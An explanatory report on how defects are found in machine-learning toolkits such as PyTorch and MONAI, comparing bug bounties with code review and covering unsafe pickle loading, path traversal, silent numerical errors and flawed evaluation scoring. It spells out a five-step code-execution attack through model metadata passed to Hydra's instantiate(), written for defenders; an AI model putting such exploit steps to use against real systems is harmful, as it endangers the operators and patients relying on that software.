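# Bug bounties and structured code review for safety-critical machine-learning software

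## What AI toolkits are and how defects in them are found and reported

An AI toolkit is shared software for building, running or testing machine-learning models. PyTorch, TensorFlow and vLLM are well-known examples. All three are open source, so anyone may read and copy the code, but a group of maintainers decides what enters the official version and handles bug reports. Companies, hospitals and laboratories build on that code, mostly without reading it. Two ways to find defects in it are bug bounties, which are standing offers to pay outsiders for valid reports, and code review, in which someone other than the author reads the code to look for defects.

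MONAI is a medical imaging toolkit built on PyTorch. Its home page, *Medical Open Network for Artificial Intelligence*, lists more than 9.5 million installs. Mayo Clinic Florida runs MONAI-packaged models in its clinical radiology pipeline, and more than 10,000 institutions can access Mayo's MONAI apps through a Siemens marketplace. One MONAI function, `algo_from_pickle`, opened saved files with pickle, Python's standard tool for saving objects to disk. A pickle file can contain instructions as well as data, so opening one from an untrusted source can run malicious code.

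A security advisory of 7 April 2026, which the code-hosting company GitLab copied into its database as GitLab's *GHSA-89gg-p5r5-q6r4* (2026), told users to upgrade to version 1.5.2, but that version still had the flaw. In a second advisory, which a security vendor reproduces as Kodem's *GHSA-QXQ5-QHX6-94QW*, the finder of the remaining flaw pointed out that the file had not changed since July 2024 and still contained all three unsafe calls. MONAI's *What's new in 1.5.2* mentions only a fix for a different advisory. The developers replaced pickle with JSON, a text format that holds only data, in version 1.6.0 (MONAI's *What’s new in 1.6.0*), which MONAI (2026) published on 11 June. Neither advisory reports an attack, and a clinic that only runs finished models may never call this function.

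People found a defect and declared it fixed, but it was still there. The question is whether paying outsiders to find bugs or reviewing the code systematically leaves fewer critical defects in toolkits like this one, including toolkits that lives depend on.

### The layers

The lowest layer of an AI toolkit is a numerical framework such as PyTorch. It does arithmetic on tensors, which are arrays of numbers stored with information about their shape, number type and location in memory. According to *Rise From The Ashes* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), users write Python, a layer of C++ routes each operation, and small programs in CUDA, NVIDIA's language for graphics processors, do the computing. A reviewer may have to follow one call through all three. The codebase is also large. Debian, a Linux distribution, counts about 1.28 million lines of Python and 900,000 of C++ in its PyTorch 2.6.0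 package, which also includes PyTorch's *Security Policy*.

Among training libraries, DeepSpeed spreads the training of a large model over many processors, and MONAI's core library supplies the parts for training on medical scans. An experiment tracker such as MLflow records the settings, results and files of each training run so that people can compare them later. The finished model is then saved to a file. Hugging Face, a company that hosts models, designed the safetensors format for such files because the older pickle-based ones could run malicious code, according to its *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026). A serving engine such as vLLM loads the file and answers users' requests. An evaluation harness, such as Inspect from the UK's AI Security Institute, gives a model a set of tasks and scores the answers.

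The PyTorch Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, hosts several of these projects, including PyTorch, DeepSpeed, vLLM and safetensors. Their codebases are separate, so a search for defects in one may not cover the others. A defect in a lower-level project can affect all the software built on it.

### Defect, vulnerability, critical defect

A defect is a fault in code that makes a program behave differently from what its developers intended or its users have reason to expect. A vulnerability is a defect that someone can exploit to break a system's security, for instance by running commands on it or shutting it down. A critical defect is one that can cause serious harm, whether or not it takes an attacker to trigger it.

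Vulnerabilities and critical defects overlap only partly. An arithmetic error that shifts the outline of a tumour on a scan is a critical defect, but nobody can use it to break into a system. It is probably also a silent defect, one that produces wrong results with no crash or error message. A crash that an outsider can trigger in a student's notebook may count as a vulnerability but do no serious harm.

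What counts as a vulnerability also depends on what the maintainers promise. *TensorFlow vulnerable to `CHECK` failure in tf.reshape via overflows*, an entry in OSV, a public database of open-source vulnerabilities, describes a crash that one malformed input can cause. But TensorFlow's security policy does not count it as a vulnerability when one model brings down a whole server, because models can exhaust resources in so many ways. PyTorch's security policy warns that the toolkit's distributed features, which let several machines work on one job, accept connections from anywhere and run whatever they receive. Someone nevertheless reported such behaviour as a vulnerability, and a list by the security vendor Corgea gives it a severity of 9.8 out of 10. The advisory's publishers later withdrew it because it "describes known functionality of PyTorch", as quoted in GitLab's *PyTorch*. The withdrawal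 did not reduce the danger to operators who expose that feature to the internet.

### Records, classes and scores

A vulnerability that becomes public usually gets a numbered record in a public list called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). A typical record is MITRE's *MONAI's unsafe use of Pickle deserialization may lead to RCE* (2025), which concerns a different MONAI function from the one above. RCE stands for remote code execution. The record's number, CVE-2025-58757, combines a year with a serial number. GitHub, one of the organisations authorised to issue these numbers, reserved it on 4 September 2025 and published the record four days later. The record lists versions up to and including 1.5.0 as affected, with no fixed version known at the time. A CVE record therefore shows that someone found a vulnerability, whether or not a fix exists.

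It also carries a weakness class from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue of the kinds of mistakes programmers make. MONAI's is CWE-502, deserialization of untrusted data, the same class as in the opening case. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (2026) examined 295 GitHub advisories for packages related to language models and found 99 weakness classes. Code injection was the most common, with 24 occurrences, and CWE-502 had 22.

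The severity score comes from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10 and labels scores from 7.0 "high" and from 9.0 "critical". In version 3.1 the scorer answers eight questions. Four concern how easy the attack is, three concern the damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability, and one asks whether the damage spreads beyond the faulty component. Each answer has a fixed weight. For CVE-2025-58757 the sum goes like this:

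- Damage: 6.42 × [1 − (1 − 0.56)³] ≈ 5.87, where 0.56 is the weight for "high" damage, here on all three counts.
- Ease of attack: 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.62 ≈ 2.84, for an attacker who can work over a network, without special difficulty or privileges, but who needs a user to open the file.

The total is 8.71, which CVSS rounds up to 8.8. If the attacker must work on the victim's machine, the first 0.85 becomes 0.55 and the score falls to 7.8. Kodem gives this score to the second advisory in the opening case. GitLab gives 7.6 to the first advisory, which concerns the same function, because its scorer assumed that the attacker works over a network, needs high privileges, and must carry out a difficult attack. These scores are less precise than their decimal places suggest.

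This base score does not reflect how likely an attack is, or whether the program runs in a game or in an operating theatre. For that reason, Abdullahi (2026) argues in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* that security teams also need data on exploitation, exposure and business impact. A CVSS rating of "critical" therefore does not mean that a defect is critical in the sense used here, and a silent defect that no attacker can exploit would normally get no score. Fewer vulnerabilities are also getting a second score. In April 2026 NIST, the US standards agency, began adding details to only some records in its National Vulnerability Database, and The Hacker News (2026) reports that the agency will no longer routinely provide its own score when the body that issued the CVE number has given one.

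### Who gets told, and when

Under coordinated disclosure, the finder reports a vulnerability privately, the maintainers fix it, and the details become public once users can install the fix. If no fix arrives by a deadline, the finder may publish anyway. The deadline is usually 90 days, a norm that Google's Project Zero, a team of vulnerability researchers, helped establish. It puts pressure on slow maintainers, but it sometimes means that attackers learn about the vulnerability before users have a fix.

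PyTorch has a private form for reporting security flaws, but not everyone uses it. Debian's *CVE-2026-4538* describes a flaw in how PyTorch 2.10.0 loads one type of file. The reporter told the project about it through a pull request, a proposed code change that is normally visible to everyone. The exploit was public by the time the record appeared, and according to the description, the project "has not reacted yet".

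Much defect reporting never reaches a formal record, so a tally of CVE records probably misses many problems that developers already know about. In *Securing the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) gathered about 2.2 million discussions from AI projects on GitHub and Hugging Face. Their trained classifier identified 312,868 of these (14%) as security-related, while explicit security keywords had found only about 1%. The 14% is an estimate, since the researchers tested their classifiers on just 100 hand-labelled posts, 18 of them about security.

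### Five ways of looking

The methods that people lump together as "security testing" differ in who does the looking and what the money buys.

| Method | Who looks | What they see | Who pays | When the search stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug bounty | Any outsider who accepts the rules | All the code if it is open source, otherwise the running product | A sponsor, per valid report | When the sponsor closes the offer |
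| Disclosure programme without pay | Any outsider | The same as in a bounty | Nobody; finders may get public thanks | No fixed end |
| Penetration test | Hired specialists who attack a system | The running system, sometimes also its code | The system's owner, for the testers' time | When the contract ends |
| Audit | Hired outside specialists who read code | Source code and design, often with the developers' help | The project or a funder, for the auditors' time | When the contract ends, with a written report |
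| Everyday code review | Other developers on the project | Each proposed change and the code around it | Employers, or volunteers with their own time | When a reviewer approves the change |

In *Don't Trust Your Model*, the bounty platform huntr has offered up to $4,000 for a confirmed vulnerability in a model file format. NVIDIA acknowledges people who report flaws in its Model Optimizer library but pays no bounty. For routine code review, PyTorch uses a program that merges a change only after the people named in the project's rules for that part of the code have reviewed it.

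A bug bounty pays for reported defects, so if no reports come in on a file, the sponsor cannot easily tell whether the file is sound or nobody looked at it. An audit pays for reviewers' time, and the auditor can at least list what the team read. Everyday code review also leaves a gap, because it starts when someone proposes a change. Nobody had changed MONAI's faulty file since July 2024, so routine work would not have prompted a reviewer to reread it.

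### Two senses of "safety-critical"

Software is safety-critical when its failure can injure or kill people, as in vehicles, aircraft and medical devices. Safety standards govern much of this software. AI toolkits become part of it when products include them, as when a radiology system uses MONAI.

The term also covers software that people rely on to judge how safe an AI model is. For example, a developer might run a thousand dangerous requests through an evaluation harness to measure how often a model refuses. If the harness counts every answer it cannot parse as a refusal, the model looks safer than it is, and the developer may release it because of that result. This defect involves no attacker or crash, and a security programme might not accept a report of it. It is easy to underrate because the harm occurs later and elsewhere.

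### Found, fixed, remaining

Defects found are those that a maintainer or programme has confirmed. Defects fixed are those whose correction is in the code by a stated date, and the fix rate is their share of the valid reports. Defects remaining are all those still in the code, known or not. Yang and colleagues, who used language models to search PyTorch's source, report 31 bugs. Maintainers had confirmed 26 of them and merged 20 patches, which makes a fix rate of about 77%. How many bugs PyTorch still has is another matter. Over any period,

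remaining at the end = present at the start − fixed + newly introduced.

This sum does not include the number of defects found. Finding a defect helps only if it leads to a fix, and developers keep adding new code in the meantime.

The number of vulnerabilities reported depends mostly on how much effort goes into searching for them. Cornelißen (2026), in *100.000 CVEs*, reports that the year's CVE records passed 100,000 on 13 November, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. Josh Bressers of the security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the new records to searches with AI. A falling count is also hard to interpret. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* found that TensorFlow accounted for 200 of the 239 vulnerabilities that it traced to 2021 in the software beneath language models, and that the yearly total then declined. The study attributes the decline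 to the gradual repair of packages like TensorFlow. That may be right, but the total would also have fallen if people had stopped searching TensorFlow or stopped recording its crashes as vulnerabilities.

A database can list the same defect more than once, so the number of entries is not an exact count of defects. In January 2026 Ji'an Zhou reported a flaw in PyTorch's restricted loader, the option meant to make pickle files safe to open. One database lists the flaw twice, as OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2286* (2026) and, through OSV, as PYSEC-2026-1856.

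Reports that a defect has been fixed also need careful reading. Zhou had found an earlier flaw in the same loader, described in OSV's *PyTorch* (2025), which PyTorch repaired in version 2.6.0. PyTorch repaired the second flaw in version 2.10.0, but Debian's *CVE-2026-24747* still lists the PyTorch packages in two Debian releases as vulnerable. A volunteer who maintains Fedora's package complained on Red Hat's bug tracker that the official record pointed to an unrelated code change, and had to search for the real patch.

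Nobody can count the remaining defects directly, but one way to judge whether there are many is to compare two independent searches of the same code. If the second search finds mostly the same defects as the first, few of that kind probably remain, but if the results hardly overlap, many probably do. Yang and colleagues found 31 bugs, 30 of which had been missed by the automated testing tools they used for comparison. Some of that gap arises because the two methods are good at finding different kinds of bug, so it can't be used to calculate how many remain, but it makes it unlikely that PyTorch is nearly free of bugs.

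## Kinds of critical defect in machine-learning software

Two searches of the same toolkit can find different bugs because the bugs arise in different ways. An attacker can hide code in a model file or send a malicious request to a server. A toolkit can also fail without an attack, when one part of the code breaks a rule that another part relies on or when the arithmetic is slightly wrong. The kind of defect largely determines whether a bounty hunter would report it and whether a reviewer could notice it.

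### Model files that run code

Loading a pickle file runs a small program that rebuilds the saved object, and that program can contain malicious code. Programmers call this flaw unsafe deserialisation, and Nguyen and colleagues found it among the most frequent problems in the 753 security discussions they read closely.

By default, PyTorch now loads only a model's weights and runs only functions from an approved list. If a user turns this setting off, a malicious file can run any code, so under PyTorch's security policy, users should never load untrusted files that way. The Safetensors format is stricter still, because its files can hold only weights and descriptive metadata. However, a safe format gives little protection if the library loading the file runs whatever it finds in the metadata.

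In January 2026 Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described this flaw in three open-source libraries: NVIDIA's NeMo, Salesforce's Uni2TS, and FlexTok, which came from Apple and a Swiss university. Uni2TS and FlexTok work only with safetensors files. The attack goes like this:

1. A model arrives with metadata that name the Python class to build and the values to build it with.
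2. The library passes the metadata, unchecked, to `instantiate()`, a function in a configuration tool called Hydra.
3. Hydra accepts the name of any function, not just of a class, and calls it with the values supplied.
4. An attacker who edits the metadata can therefore name `exec`, which runs text as Python code, and supply a program as the text.
5. The program runs when someone loads the model.

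The flaw in NeMo appears to date from 2020 or earlier, and by January 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 700 models in NeMo's format. Unit 42 reported the flaws to the affected libraries' developers in April 2025, and all of them fixed their libraries. As of December 2025, the team had seen no attacks that used the flaws.

Some repairs were much better than others. Hydra's developers wrote a list of forbidden functions, but an attacker can evade it with an indirect name such as `enum.bltns.eval`. NVIDIA's repair looks up what the name refers to and compares the result with a list of permitted classes and modules. A reviewer who confirmed only that a check existed would have approved both repairs.

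PyTorch warns users that models are programs, and its security policy does not count harm from running untrusted models as a vulnerability. According to Unit 42, users of the three libraries had no such warning.

### Web flaws in trackers and servers

Experiment trackers and serving engines are often web applications, so they have the same flaws. One of the oldest is path traversal. Suppose a tracker keeps the files of run 42 in the folder `/data/runs/42` and lets users request them by name. The server adds the requested name to the folder's path and opens the file at that location. If a user asks for `../../../etc/passwd`, each `..` moves up one folder, and the server returns a system file. To prevent this, the server should work out the final path before opening the file and refuse any path outside the folder. Unit 42 notes that researchers at the security company JFrog found flaws of this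 type in applications that use the newer, safer model formats.

The consequences can be worse than a leaked file. In August 2025, The Hacker News reported flaws in NVIDIA's Triton Inference Server, an open-source tool for running trained models. An attacker without an account could combine the flaws to take complete control of the server.

A web page can also let remote attackers exploit a local weakness. *Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes such a case in LLaMA-Factory, a toolkit for adapting language models. Users enter the location of an adapter, a small add-on to a model, on the toolkit's web page. The code passed that location to PyTorch's loader without the safe setting, so a stranger could run code on the server by entering the location of a malicious file.

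The researchers then found the same flaw in ms-swift, a similar toolkit, although the code looked different. In ms-swift, the web page puts the adapter's location into a command, the server runs the command as a new process, and that process loads the file. A search for a direct call from the web page to the loader would therefore miss the flaw. The fix in LLaMA-Factory did not protect ms-swift users, and someone who read only one project's code would not have known that the other had the same flaw.

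Dong and colleagues also collected 251 vulnerabilities that became public from January 2024 onwards in 18 AI projects. For 232 of them they could find out how an attack works. The patterns that recurred most across projects were:

| Pattern | Vulnerabilities | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| Requests that exhaust a server's memory or processors | 16 | 4 |
| Ways around access controls | 13 | 4 |
| Tricking a server into fetching an address that the attacker chose | 11 | 7 |
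| Unsafe loading of model files | 9 | 5 |

These make up only 49 of the 232, so the rest are fairly scattered. The sample comes from public advisories, vendors' write-ups and huntr's reports, so it leans towards flaws that security researchers look for.

Vulnerabilities that let attackers make a service unavailable were also the most common kind in *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories*, which covered 890 vulnerabilities in packages used by 52 language-model projects. Half of the 890 had been in the code for more than 56 months before disclosure, compared with 39 months for Python packages in general.

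### A shape rule that the C++ code does not check

Many models represent each word or product as a list of numbers called an embedding. PyTorch's EmbeddingBag operation takes groups ("bags") of items, looks up their embeddings and adds or averages them within each bag. PyTorch's documentation page, *EmbeddingBag*, gives an example in which the input is a flat list of eight item numbers (1, 2, 4, 5, 4, 3, 2, 9). A second list, the offsets, gives the position where each bag starts. Here the offsets are 0 and 4, so there are two bags of four items.

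The documentation says that if the items form a flat list, the offsets must be a flat list too. If the items form a grid, each row is a bag and the caller must leave the offsets out. Yang and colleagues explain that the underlying C++ code did not enforce this rule and accepted forbidden combinations as valid. Code that does this can compute the wrong memory addresses, and then it may crash or read data that belongs to something else. They cite a 2023 bug report in which a direct call to the underlying operation crashed without an error message. The fix is to add a few explicit checks of the dimensions.

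An earlier PyTorch fix to the same operation, *fix segfault for EmbeddingBag on CPU slow path when include_last_offset is true*, describes a case in which a user supplied 55 items and eleven offsets, the last of which was 53. When `include_last_offset` is true, the last offset marks the end of the list, so it should have been 55. The code had allocated space for ten results, and the two leftover items were assigned to an eleventh bag that did not exist. The program then read memory outside the array and crashed.

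PyTorch's developers have added other missing checks to this operation too. *EmbeddingBag segfault for out-of-bounds idx* added a check for item numbers beyond the end of the embedding table. Soulitzer's *Add check that embedding_bag's weight is 2D* made sure that the table has two dimensions. Each repair answered a separate bug report. A reviewer who checked every input against the documentation and the C++ file might have found all these defects at once, but would need to read both Python and C++.

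Missing checks like these were common in older code. In *Characterizing and Understanding Software Security Vulnerabilities in Machine Learning Libraries*, Shiri Harzevili, Shin and colleagues studied 683 vulnerabilities that developers of seven libraries had fixed by September 2021. They traced 31% to mistakes with data types, a category that includes failing to check a tensor's shape. By type of vulnerability, 33% were memory errors such as leaks, 29% numeric errors such as integers too large for their storage, and 14% reads or writes beyond the end of a buffer. They defined "vulnerability" broadly, and their table counts only 36 CVE records, all for TensorFlow, so some of the 683 are probably ordinary bugs that nobody could exploit.

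### Silent numerical errors

Code can break a rule without crashing. Yang and colleagues found a silent defect in the code that trains a model containing AvgPool3d, an operation that averages neighbouring values in three-dimensional data such as medical scans. Training depends on gradients, which determine how far and in which direction each weight moves. To find the gradients for a given scan, the code has to skip the scans before it, each of which takes up depth × height × width × channels, but it left out the depth. With a depth of four, it placed the start of the second scan a quarter of the way through the first, and could train the model on the wrong numbers without any error message.

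Other silent errors come from mathematics that looks right. Large batches of text often don't fit in a processor's memory, so training programs split the batch, process each piece separately and combine the gradients before changing the weights. This is called gradient accumulation, and it should give the same result as processing one large batch. The usual measure of error, the loss, is an average over tokens (words or pieces of words). Suppose one piece has 10 tokens with a mean loss of 2.0 and another has 90 tokens with a mean loss of 1.0.

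- Averaging the two means gives (2.0 + 1.0) / 2 = 1.5.
- Averaging over all tokens gives (10 × 2.0 + 90 × 1.0) / 100 = 1.1.

The second answer is correct. In the first, each token in the short piece counts nine times as much as each token in the long one. The gradients have the same bias, so short pieces have too much influence on the model. The error disappears when all the pieces contain the same number of tokens, so a test with such data would miss it.

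Until October 2024, Hugging Face's Transformers library, which many people use to train language models, calculated the loss incorrectly when the examples for one update were split into pieces. *Bugs in LLM Training* (Daniel and Michael, 2024), by the developers of the training library Unsloth, credits one researcher with discovering the error in 2021 and another with rediscovering it three years later. Daniel and Michael trained on 16 examples per update and varied only how they split them. The loss was higher when they used more pieces. Removing the division by the number of tokens made the loss curves match, which showed that the division caused the error. Rounding was a popular explanation, but more precise arithmetic did not close the gap.

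Their proof that the faulty method always gives a higher loss holds only under special assumptions, one of which is that every text has the same total loss. If the short piece in the example has a mean loss of 1.0 and the long piece 2.0, the faulty method still gives 1.5, but the true mean is 1.9. A developer who watched only for suspiciously high losses could miss this error.

Hugging Face's *Fixing Gradient Accumulation* (2024) appeared the day after Unsloth's post. The company shipped a correction in less than 24 hours, starting with the most popular models, and planned to ask volunteers to help with the rest. Somebody had spotted the defect three years earlier, but the first repair came only after enough people took notice. It is less clear how much harm the defect did. Daniel and Michael measured a difference in the trained weights several times larger than rounding alone would explain,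 but that difference does not measure how well the models worked.

Software that serves models can also fail silently. On 25 August 2025, Anthropic changed the code its Claude models use to choose the next token. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, the change triggered a dormant bug in XLA, a compiler that translates model code for Google's TPU chips. The bug affected requests to Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks (InfoQ, 2025). Two other faults overlapped with it, so users' complaints did not point to a single cause. One fault sent requests to the wrong servers, including up to 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour. The other sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions.

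In 2026 Hugging Face's developers found a training error while testing a new reinforcement-learning method, which trains a model by rewarding good outputs. Their test rewarded the model only for writing less, which any working method should teach it within a few steps, so they noticed the failure. Hugging Face's *Defeating the trainer-generator precision mismatch in TRL* (2026) traces it to a difference in numerical precision between the part of the software that generates text and the part that updates the model.

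### How common silent defects are, and why they go unnoticed

*Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined `torch.compile`, which translates PyTorch models into faster code. PyTorch's developers marked 296 bug reports as high priority in the year to April 2025. In 57 of these reports (19%), compiled models silently gave wrong outputs. Almost as many reports involved this problem as involved crashes. One such silent bug stopped the training of OLMo, an open language model, from converging.

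The researchers then studied 116 confirmed bugs of this type from two years of reports. About 38% arose when the compiler replaced operations with faster versions, 34% when it handled memory, and 20% when it recorded the model's structure (the published shares do not quite add up to 100%). The most common single cause, at 22%, was mishandling of operations that overwrite a tensor in place. If two names refer to the same memory and the compiler fails to track that, a change made under one name may not appear under the other. Existing automated testing tools caught only about a third of the bugs the researchers tried them on. The sample includes only bugs that somebody noticed and PyTorch's developers explained, so the true number is certainly higher.

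The code around a model seems to be at least as risky as the model itself. *torchtest2* (2026) examined 27 silent bugs from two earlier collections. A tool that checks a model before training could not catch 21 of them, mostly because they were in the training loop, data handling, the distribution of work across processors, or the framework. The sample is small, but a review that covers only the model definition would probably miss most bugs of this kind. *Ekka* (2026), a University of Washington project, worked with 17 silent bugs from two serving engines, vLLM and SGLang, and found four new ones that developers confirmed.

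People can notice a wrong number only if they know the right one, and nobody knows the right one for most calculations inside a large model. *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026) sorts silent bugs into nine categories and concludes that no universal test can catch them all. Partial tests exist. For example, a developer can run the same operation on two types of processor and compare the results, although this misses any mistake that both versions share. Red Hat's *torch.nn.NLLLoss has inconsistent error handling* describes a mismatch between processors. When given an empty input and the wrong number type, PyTorch reports an error on an ordinary processor but returns "not a number" on an NVIDIA one.

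Small differences in output are also normal, because computers round numbers, and adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. A reply in the forum thread *Embedding became non-deterministic in PyTorch 2.11* confirms that PyTorch does not guarantee repeatable results by default. A changed output therefore may or may not indicate a defect.

Training also tolerates a surprising amount of error. The best evidence comes from studies of faulty chips rather than faulty code. Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, found that corrupted calculations usually changed the gradients only slightly, but could leave a model with different weights and sometimes made the loss jump. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, warn that such corruption can look like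 harmless noise. A software error of the same size would presumably be just as easy to miss, so a falling loss curve is weak evidence that the code is correct.

### Defects in evaluation software

Bugs in training code can distort measurements, as can a harness that miscounts refusals. The gradient-accumulation error caused two training runs that differed only in how they split the data to report different losses. Two of the bugs in *torchtest2* affected testing more directly.

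One defect involved dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training so that it does not rely too heavily on any of them. Dropout should be off during testing, but it stayed on in one module, so any test measured a randomly weakened version of the model. This is a nuisance in an ordinary benchmark, but it is more serious in a test of whether a model can help build a weapon, because the weakened model may look safer than the one users will get.

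The other bug was an accuracy score computed on tensors of mismatched shapes. If one tensor is a column and the other a row, PyTorch can "broadcast" them, which means it stretches both into a grid instead of reporting an error. Suppose a detector has to find 10 dangerous requests among 100, and it flags exactly 10. The program should make 100 comparisons, one per request. With broadcasting, it compares every prediction with every label, for a total of 10,000. Of these, 10 × 10 + 90 × 90 = 8,200 agree, so the program reports an accuracy of 82%.

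A broadcasting mistake in scoring code can make it report the same accuracy whichever requests a detector flags. If ten of 100 requests are dangerous and the detector flags ten, the code reports 82%. The true accuracy is 100% if the detector caught all the dangerous requests and 80% if it missed them all, but 82% is plausible enough that nobody may look into it. A reader who knows about broadcasting could spot the mistake in a single line, but only if someone thinks the scoring code is worth reading.

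### What outsiders can show and readers can see

Bounty rules favour some of these four kinds of defect over others. Reports should include a working demonstration that someone could exploit the flaw in realistic conditions, according to Huntr's *Participation Guidelines*. Huntr's team will probably mark a report as informational if it concerns an error in a local library with no network features, or a local library that loads pickle files, unless remote users can upload those files. Huntr's separate bounty for model file formats may still cover some loading flaws.

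| Kind of defect | Can an outsider demonstrate it? | Would a typical bounty pay? | Could a reader of the code see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model file that runs code | Yes, with a file that runs a harmless command | Often, if remote users can supply the file; less likely for a purely local library | Usually, by finding each loading function and tracing what reaches it |
| Web flaw in a tracker or server | Yes, on the outsider's own copy of the server | Usually, if the damage is realistic | Usually, though ms-swift's detour through a separate command makes it harder |
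| Shape rule that the C++ code does not check | Yes, if the outsider finds an input that causes a crash | Probably not, unless a remote user can trigger it | Yes, but only by comparing the Python rule with the C++ code |
| Silent numerical error | Only with a trusted result to compare against | Almost never, since there is usually nothing to exploit | Sometimes, if the reader knows the mathematics and checks it |

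## How a bug bounty works, from scope to fix

Suppose that in September 2025 a bug hunter, someone who looks for flaws in the hope of a reward, found a path traversal flaw in an open-source library that Google publishes. Users would have been safer only after the hunter wrote a report, Google accepted it, and a developer fixed the code. A report can fail at any of these steps, and a hunter who expects that may never start looking.

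### Scope, prices and submission

The sponsor of a bug bounty decides which flaws qualify. Google's open-source programme covers the latest versions of the software in its public repositories, and its rules list path traversal among the qualifying flaws. If the flaw is in third-party code that a project uses, the hunter must tell that code's owner and wait until 30 days after the fix before reporting it to Google. Google pays nothing for flaws in projects it marks as experimental.

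Many sponsors use a platform such as HackerOne or Bugcrowd, which receives the reports and handles payments. In these programs, the sponsor chooses the scope and rewards, but the platform decides who may take part (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era*, 2026). Immunefi limits newcomers to one report a day until they have earned a reward. Cantina takes a deposit with each report and keeps it if the report is spam.

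Vague or outdated scopes frustrate hunters and can keep bugs from being reported. Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues interviewed 24 hunters for *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty* (2023). Ten recalled frustrating experiences with imprecise scopes, and two said they might keep a possible bug to themselves to avoid an argument about scope. Sixteen thought it risky to work for a sponsor that hadn't promised not to sue hunters who follow the rules.

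The sponsor also sets the rewards. For a path traversal flaw, Google offered $500 to $7,500 in its most sensitive open-source projects and $101 to $3,133.70 in ordinary ones, and a panel decided the final amount. Rewards can change while a hunter is working. Google cut some Chrome rewards in 2026, then in October quadrupled the base rates for memory-safety flaws (Kovacs, 2026, *Google Partially Reverses Chrome Bug Bounty Cuts*). A sponsor can also withdraw the offer. That same month, Google temporarily stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities in its open-source programme, because automated submissions had risen sharply and many were invalid (Keverenge, 2026, *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*), so it would not now accept the report in this example.

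Google asks that a submission include a working demonstration against a recent version, a description of the impact and an attack scenario. Weak evidence is a common problem, but demanding strong evidence can also cause problems. Oyama and colleagues cite the security company GitGuardian, which reported leaked private keys. Triagers closed the reports without payment because they wanted proof that GitGuardian could have obtained only by carrying out an attack.

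### Triage, duplicates and severity

Google's own security engineers triage the reports it receives. Other sponsors hire the platform's staff to do this, and Huntr passes reports to the project's maintainers. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) finds that most reports to Google's programmes do not lead to a confirmed product bug.

For *From Reviewers' Lens*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) collected 9,942 public reports from HackerOne, of which the sponsors had rejected 1,400. The real share of rejections is probably much higher, since hunters and sponsors have little reason to publish a failed report. The researchers also looked at why sponsors rejected reports about leaked information, the most common type. Some hunters had reported intended behaviour or harmless details, such as a version number. Other problems were out of scope, belonged to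 another company's software, or were real but too minor to act on.

Zheng and colleagues also compared pairs of very similar reports that had different outcomes. Hunters with better reputations tended to get the better outcome. Triagers seem to judge reports partly by who sent them, although these hunters' reports may have been more convincing in ways the comparison didn't capture.

Even a correct report earns nothing if someone else sent it first. Google usually pays once per underlying cause, and it closes a report if its own staff had already found the problem. The hunter cannot check whether someone had already found it. Four of Akgul and colleagues' interviewees said it helps when the sponsor adds them to the earlier report, because they can then see that it exists.

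The sponsor next rates the severity, which largely sets the reward, so the hunter has a reason to describe the worst that could happen. *Narratives Mislead* (Feng, Li and Zhang, October 2026) tested how well language models rate severity from such descriptions. Eight models rated 240 Huntr reports for which the maintainers and the hunter had agreed on a CVSS score. The best combination of model and prompt chose the right level, such as "medium" or "high", for 49.58% of the reports. Always answering "medium" would have scored 39.17%. With every prompt, every model rated at least 45% of the reports too high. Extra training on other reports raised the best result to 56.25%, but the researchers chose the training settings using the same 240 reports, so that figure is optimistic.

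The models often rated possible consequences as if the hunter had demonstrated them. In one report, the hunter showed that an attacker could overwrite files, and mentioned that the attacker might use this to plant login keys. The flaw disclosed no data, so the agreed rating for confidentiality was "none", but every model that gave a usable answer rated it "high". Models also defaulted to the worst case when a report left out a fact, and they classified severe damage as damage that spreads beyond the faulty component.

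Most of the models in the main test are now old, but Claude Opus 5.5 made a similar mistake in a smaller trial. A report showed that a website let users change their email address without entering a password. Opus gave a score of 6.1, reasoning that an attacker could take over the account, although the hunter had never claimed this. When the researchers rearranged the report to separate evidence from claims, the score fell to 4.2.

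People are not consistent either. Huntr's published score for that flaw is 8.1, and the National Vulnerability Database's is 3.5. The two sources disagreed on three of the four reports that Feng and colleagues examined closely. Feng and colleagues did not test human triagers, but Huntr's 8.1 is also based on the takeover that the report did not claim, so at least one score that people agreed on contains the same error.

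### Payment, fix and publication

A panel at Google usually decides on the reward within two or three weeks of accepting a report. Disputes are common, and 16 of the 24 interviewees had disagreed with a sponsor's assessment. A platform that mediates generally cannot overrule the sponsor. Some sponsors pay extra for reports that make the bug easier to fix. OpenAI multiplies the base reward for high-quality reports, and since November 2026 an exceptional finding can earn up to $172,000 including bonuses (Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*).

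The panel may decide before anyone has fixed the flaw. The product team makes the fix, and a security engineer then checks it. In open-source projects, the maintainers do this work. Ayala, Tung and Garcia (2025), in *Investigating Vulnerability Disclosures in Open-Source Software Using Bug Bounty Reports*, studied 4,033 bounty reports on open-source projects, from Huntr and HackerOne. About 65% were closed within a month of submission and 83% within three months. These figures make the projects look faster than they are, because the sample contains only published reports and so leaves out those still waiting for an answer. Huntr tried to speed up the process by paying maintainers for fixes as well as hunters for reports.

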